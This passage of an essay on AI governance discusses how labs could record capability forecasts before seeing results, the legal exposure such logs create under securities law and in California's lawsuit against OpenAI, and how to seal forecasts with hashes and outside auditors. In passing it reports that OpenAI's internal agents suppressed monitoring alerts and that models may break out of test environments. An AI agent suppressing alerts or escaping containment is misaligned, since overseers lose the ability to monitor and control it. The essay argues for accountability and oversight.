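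Staff also need protection when they report that somebody has changed a forecast after the result or left out an inaccurate one. California's SB 53 may not protect an employee who reports a missing forecast, so the lab's own policy should explicitly protect such reports. As in James Reason's "just culture", the policy shouldn't protect recklessness, such as a manager ignoring a correct forecast that the model would be dangerous.

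### Forecasts as evidence

A lab's lawyers may worry about a log of surprises more than its researchers do, because a listed company's log can contain information that would move its share price. A model that is much better than expected might bring in more revenue, or its hacking ability might delay its release. This concern applies to Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026, as WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record* reported.

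US law forbids employees to trade on important information that the public doesn't have, and Regulation FD stops companies from giving it selectively to investors. Neither rule prevents a lab from keeping a log, or from showing it to an evaluator who has agreed to keep it confidential. But the easiest way to comply is to let very few people see the log, which would leave fewer people to notice a missing entry.

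Anthropic has already taken a step that reduces this problem. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, after two early chances to sell some shares, most employees must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling, twice the legal minimum that Mint gives. One purpose is to let executives discuss sensitive information with staff more openly. The plans don't remove the difficulty entirely, because an employee can't lawfully set one up while holding important secret information, and a surprising score could count as that.

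Listing on a stock exchange also changes the legal status of a lab's public warnings. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's prospectus as saying that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". The State of AI, a commentary site, points out that such statements are legal representations to people deciding whether to buy the stock, and that they carry liability. American courts have sometimes found a warning misleading when it described something that had already happened as only a possibility. If Anthropic's records showed that several models had far exceeded their forecasts and had safeguards built for weaker models, shareholders could argue that the company had described a known problem as hypothetical.

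California's lawsuit against OpenAI raises the same issue outside securities law. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the state was suing the company for knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes his office as calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment.

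Whether an attack was foreseeable depends partly on what the company expected, so written forecasts would be obvious evidence. If staff had predicted that the models could break out of a test environment, the state could use that to show that OpenAI knew of the danger. If they had predicted much weaker models, OpenAI could use that in its defence. But this defence would be less convincing if the log showed that the company's last several forecasts of hacking ability had also been too low, because by then it should have expected to be wrong again.

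Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta's case cites the company's own October disclosure that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A lawyer could conclude from this that companies should write down and publish less.

Staying silent carries legal risks too. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, and *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings. Destroying records to obstruct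 a federal investigation is a crime. OpenAI says California's suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. No court has yet tested the state's allegations, so it is too early to know whether a careful record would help or hurt a company at trial.

Lawmakers could reduce labs' incentive to leave surprises unrecorded. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is a partial model. It generally keeps the error analyses that hospitals send to approved safety organisations out of lawsuits, but patients' medical records remain available as evidence. A similar law for AI could protect a lab's analysis of why a forecast failed and the names of the people who reported it, while leaving forecasts, scores and dates open to investigators. Protecting the whole log would go too far, because a company that knew its model was dangerous could hide the proof there.

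### Sealed forecasts

Readers outside the company also need to know that staff wrote each forecast before they saw the result. The lab can prove this without revealing the forecast early by running the document through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. Nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same code. The lab publishes the code before training and the document afterwards, and anyone can check that they match. The document should include a string of random characters so that a competitor can't work out the forecast by testing likely ones against the published code.

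A published code proves when a lab wrote a forecast, but not that it wrote only one. A lab could publish codes for fifty different forecasts and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. An outside party can prevent this by holding the forecasts itself, accepting one per test at each agreed date, and checking that the lab eventually scores them all.

METR's work at Anthropic is a partial precedent, since METR saw unreleased benchmark scores as well as forecasts. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the heavy redactions in METR's report. He said that publishing what drives the company's progress would damage it commercially and give others a roadmap for going faster. METR acknowledged, in the German text at uncutnews.ch, that the public has to rely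 on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Forecast records would be easier to publish safely, because summary figures would not reveal a training method. The outside party could release the number of forecasts, the number of results above and below the ranges, the average interval score and the number of blanks, with totals for each generation of models. Readers could then do the 5-in-20 calculation themselves and see whether the misses were spread over several models or all came from one.

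Somebody would still have to check that the lab had handed over everything. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) argues for independent audits of AI safety controls, modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under that law, management assesses a company's financial controls and, at many listed companies, an outside auditor verifies them. An auditor could sample results from the test computers' logs and look for the forecast the lab had registered before each one.
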